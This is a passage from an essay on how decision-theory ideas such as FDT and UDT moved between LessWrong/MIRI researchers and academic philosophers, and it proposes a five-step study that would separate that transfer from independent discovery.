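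Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which proposes a separate theory of commitment, quotes Christiano's view that academics' lack of interest comes partly from a disagreement about what decision theory is for. Someone might reject FDT as an account of rational choice and still want a machine to follow it. A survey should ask about these two views separately, or it will count that person as a supporter or an opponent depending on how they read the question.

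### People who belong to both groups

Co-authored papers are easier to identify than opinions. Levinstein's work with Soares is the clearest case of an academic philosopher and a MIRI researcher developing FDT together. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) also came from a mixed team, made up of MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Carl Shulman, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Shulman had suggested that MacAskill write his critique of FDT, and Oesterheld and Treutlein had worked on decision theory at a non-university research institute, from a point of view close to LessWrong's.

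Their paper argues that an altruist who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct should generally act as EDT recommends. If the universe is large enough to contain many agents whose decisions correlate with hers, then under EDT her choice is evidence about what all of them will do, so far more is at stake if EDT is true than if CDT is. The argument doesn't need FDT. MacAskill was working with people close to the online community two years after he had published his objections to its best-known theory, which shows that a philosopher can collaborate with such people without accepting that theory.

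Counting mixed teams would require a rule for assigning people to groups, because people move between them. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and discussed FDT with MIRI's researchers while he worked for a grant-maker. Oesterheld wrote with Treutlein outside academia and later published with Conitzer in a philosophy journal. The safest rule is to record each person's employer, training and earlier online writing as of the date of each paper. A single label for a whole career would miscount some transfers between groups as exchanges within one group.

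Meetings give people a chance to learn from each other. Soares and Levinstein presented their work to philosophers at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017. The conferences on "Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence", and the related issue of the journal *Synthese*, joined the two subjects under one title. An attendance list shows who could have heard an idea, but an attendee may have known it already or missed the talk. The list becomes useful when one can compare what an attendee wrote before and after the meeting.

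### A study that could separate transfer from independent discovery

Two people who start from Nozick's puzzle can easily reach the same idea independently, so a study of transfer needs to estimate how often this happens. The forum's history offers a way to do this, because its members kept some ideas, such as the "agent simulates predictor" problem and UDT2, on a private mailing list for a year or more. An academic who wrote down one of these ideas while it was still private, and who had no contact with the list's members, must have found it independently.

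The study could have five steps:

1. *Choose the ideas.* The comparison set should include online ideas that were public from the start, online ideas that began on the private list, and academic ideas with dated drafts, such as Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The researchers should choose the set before they look at any citations, since they would otherwise tend to pick cases where they already suspect borrowing.
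2. *Date them.* For each idea, they find the earliest draft, post or message that contains it, and the date on which people outside the group could first have read it.
3. *Look for matches.* Coders read later texts from the other group with names and dates removed and decide whether they contain the same idea. They also code texts on unrelated subjects, which shows how readily they find matches that aren't there.
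4. *Trace the route.* For each match, the researchers collect references, acknowledgements, successive drafts and lists of people who attended the same meetings. They ask authors for drafts from before a journal's review as well, because the anonymous version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* had removed the citations to Dai and Yudkowsky.
5. *Interview the authors.* They ask what each author had read and when, before they tell her which similarity interests them.

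The private ideas then serve as the comparison group. Suppose, for illustration, that academics wrote down 2 of 20 online ideas within two years while those ideas were private, and 8 of 20 others within two years after they became public. If the rate of independent discovery were the same for both groups, we would expect academics to have written down about 2 of the 8 anyway, so about 6 may be due to transfer.

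The comparison is fair only if the two sets of ideas were equally easy to find. Members of the list may have held back ideas that were more technical or less finished, which academics would be less likely to reach independently. The estimate for independent discovery would then be too low and the estimate for transfer too high. There may also be far fewer than twenty private ideas, which would make the result very uncertain.

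In individual cases, small arbitrary details are better evidence of transfer than large ideas. Anyone who thinks hard about Newcomb's problem may decide that an agent should choose a policy, but a puzzle about extortion doesn't have to be called "XOR blackmail" or involve termites. Mistakes are even better evidence, because a later paper that repeated Yudkowsky and Soares's mistaken figure of $999,000 for one-boxing would very probably have copied it from them, directly or indirectly. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared errors in the same way to work out which copy a scribe worked from.

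Interviews need supporting documents because people forget what they have read. Dai, for example, thought he had read Meacham's and Spohn's papers and then forgotten them. An author may also believe that an idea was her own when she had heard it in a conversation years earlier. Old emails, notes and reading lists can correct both kinds of mistake.

The findings would count as follows:

| Evidence | For transfer | Against transfer |
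|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The idea enters the author's drafts soon after her first known contact with the other group | The idea is already in a draft from before any contact |
| References and acknowledgements | She credits a person or text from the other group for the idea | She credits a different source that contains the whole idea |
| Wording and details | She repeats an arbitrary name, number or mistake | She reaches the same conclusion with different terms and examples |
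| Interviews | She remembers learning the idea from the other group, and her notes or messages agree | She describes another route to it, and her notes or messages agree |
| Comparison set | Public ideas reappear much more often than private ones | Public and private ideas reappear equally often |

The right-hand column omits missing acknowledgements because they are weak evidence. Authors don't always cite informal sources, and an idea may reach them through someone else, as Gauthier's may have reached LessWrong. Different wording is modest evidence, since authors who borrow an idea usually have to translate it into the language of their own field. Dated drafts are stronger evidence, but they can rule out transfer only if the record of contacts is reasonably complete. The comparison between public and private ideas doesn't depend on authors' memory or willingness to give credit, but it can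 only estimate the total amount of transfer. It can't show which two of the eight ideas in the example academics would have found anyway.
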